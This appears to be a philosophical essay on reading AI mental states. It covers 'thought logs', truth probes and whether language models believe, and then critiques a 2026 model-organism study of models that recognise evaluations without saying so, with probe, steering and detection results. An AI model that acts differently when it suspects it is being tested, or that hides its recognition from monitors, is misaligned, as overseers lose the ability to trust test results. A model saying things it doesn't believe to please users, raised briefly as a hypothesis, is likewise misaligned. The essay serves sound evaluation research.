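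Chalmers puts more hope in internal methods, but he wants them to find more than concepts. The concepts *kill* and *humans* might both be active whether a model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model might have it as a goal, believe it is true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, and Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists them as they occur. In a chess game, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then a goal of making that move.

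Truth probes fall far short of this. They need statements already known to be true or false, they usually test one proposition at a time, and there is no obvious way to extend them to goals. Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on testing more than one proposition by training separate probes for people's names and for countries, and another to detect which name the model has bound to which country. Together, these probes can identify the proposition that Greg lives in Italy without a probe trained for that fact.

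A thought log would also need to be checked against behaviour. If belief and desire are partly defined by the actions they lead to, a log that recorded the chess model's goal and judgment would be suspect if the model kept making a move that didn't fit them. Friedman and Duede want behavioural tests because probes leave too many hypotheses open. Chalmers's principle gives a deeper reason, because it makes a tendency to act part of what the log is supposed to record.

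Chalmers suggests avoiding arguments about whether AI systems have minds by looking for "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat could have these, because it represents the current temperature and aims for a target temperature. The claim that a model has such attitudes is much easier to defend, and generalized attitudes may be enough for predicting what the model will do. But the notion is too broad to distinguish belief from acceptance, so researchers who care about that difference will need to add to it.

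In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein treat representation and belief as separate questions. They argue that language models represent the world on any of five kinds of theory. These variously require internal states to carry information, cause behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, or have arisen through selection. Much of the evidence they give comes from the network trained on Othello games. Probes misread only 1.7% of board squares, and editing the represented board changed the network's moves. The network also played equally well after an opening move that never appeared in its training games. As evidence of mirrored structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3 saw examples matching names for reds to numerical colour values and could then match names for blues.

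The argument is attractive because it doesn't require choosing a theory. But much of the evidence for the different conditions comes from different models, so it doesn't show that any one state meets all five. The evidence is also stronger for the claim that models represent something than for any claim about exactly what they represent.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of belief open, because belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and rewording a question slightly can change what a model does. They offer two possible replies. The first is that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour, in which case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Confirming the second reply would require a working lie detector.

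### A model trained to mark tests

A weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise them as tests and behave differently. AI companies usually measure this recognition by having another model search the tested model's reasoning text for remarks about being tested. Fewer remarks could mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or that it mentions fewer of those it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor.

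A probe might detect cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, but checking the probe requires knowing which prompts the model recognised as tests. Asking the model afterwards changes the situation. The source of the prompt doesn't show this either, because a model may take a benchmark question for an ordinary request. Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing labels by training a model to signal when it recognises a test. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have a particular property, by analogy with laboratory mice.

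The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models called X100. According to the documents, X100 models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model learned to add the sign, but it also discussed the habit at length in its reasoning. Further training on edited answers removed most of this discussion and kept the sign. The table gives the share of answers with the sign when the prompt only identifies the model as an X100, and when it also includes a statement about the situation.

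| Prompts | No further statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The sign is clearly related to evaluation, since a single statement can nearly eliminate it. Without such a statement, it mostly tracks whether the prompt looks like an exam. Across 3,176 prompts, it tended to appear where the original model's output had described the question as looking like a test (a rank correlation of 0.42), and was slightly less likely to appear where that output had suggested the user was trying to evaluate the model (−0.09).

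Donnelly and colleagues then built ten linear probes from the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant, and applied them to the trained model's activations before the sign appeared. Four probes were average differences in activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce real use. Two of these came from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, one came from Anthropic, and Donnelly and colleagues wrote the fourth. The other six came from the original model's reasoning. A judge model labelled passages for suspicion of the user's intent, for remarks that a question looked like a test, or for either. For each label, Donnelly and colleagues built one probe as an average difference and another as a trained classifier.

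The probes did best just before the model began to reason. The table shows the AUROC at that point (0.5 is chance) for one of Hua and colleagues' directions and for the best of the ten, which was the average difference for either kind of remark.

| Prompts | Announced test or real use (Hua and colleagues) | Either kind of remark |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.931 | 0.850 |
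| EvalAwareBench, harmful requests with added cues | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers, harmful requests with hints of a test | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

All four directions from announced contrasts scored below chance on WildChat, and their medians ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. The high scores on BBH mean little, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. When the model started to reason, the score of Hua and colleagues' direction fell from 0.931 to 0.427 on the same problems. Two other kinds of method did about as well as the best probe. Translating activations into words reached a median of 0.717 at best, and training a copy of the model to answer questions about activations reached 0.632.

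Yet Hua and colleagues' direction was the most effective for steering. Pushing activations along it towards "evaluation" raised the rate of section signs on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2%. On WildChat, where the direction could not predict the sign at all, the rates were 37.5% and 0.9%. Perhaps adding the direction works much like announcing a test in the prompt, while the model usually recognises tests by other cues. If so, the direction can change the model's verdict even though activations along it do not ordinarily reflect that verdict.

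### Whether the section sign is a reference case

Donnelly and colleagues call the sign both a ground-truth label and a proxy for awareness. The invented documents are the reason to treat it as a reference. They gave the model a rule about what it believes, so the model had to follow the rule using whatever way it already had of recognising a test. If so, training created only the link to the sign, and the sign indicates a state that the researchers didn't define. The effect of the words "not an evaluation" supports this reading.

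The later training makes it less convincing. Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark answers that contained the sign and WildChat answers that didn't. They also trained the model to prefer these to copies with the sign removed from benchmark answers or added to WildChat ones. This partly rewarded the model for sorting prompts by source, the label they had rejected as inconclusive. A teleosemanticist could say that this training gave the sign the function of marking prompts that resemble benchmarks. On that reading, the sign would be correct on a real user's exam-like question, whereas it would be a mistake there if it meant "someone is evaluating me".

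The sign also seems to miss cases. On AgentHarm, which gives models harmful tasks to carry out with tools, it appeared in only 6.3% of runs even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to how different these tasks look from the training prompts. They are probably right, but they are treating the missing signs as failures to report awareness, or at least as failures to recognise a test that the prompt had announced. If the sign defined awareness, there would be no such failures to explain. They evidently have some idea of awareness that doesn't come from the sign, and they use it to judge where the sign can be trusted.

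The sign is therefore best treated as another operational test, with the unusual advantage that its makers know how they produced it. It is ground truth only for whether the model will print a section sign, which the probes predict poorly. Whether they also detect awareness poorly cannot be judged without knowing how closely the sign tracks awareness. Suppose the model recognised a test in 66% of the cases with a sign and failed to recognise one in 66% of the cases without. A perfect yes-or-no detector of awareness would then have an AUROC of 0.66 against the sign, the same as the best probe.
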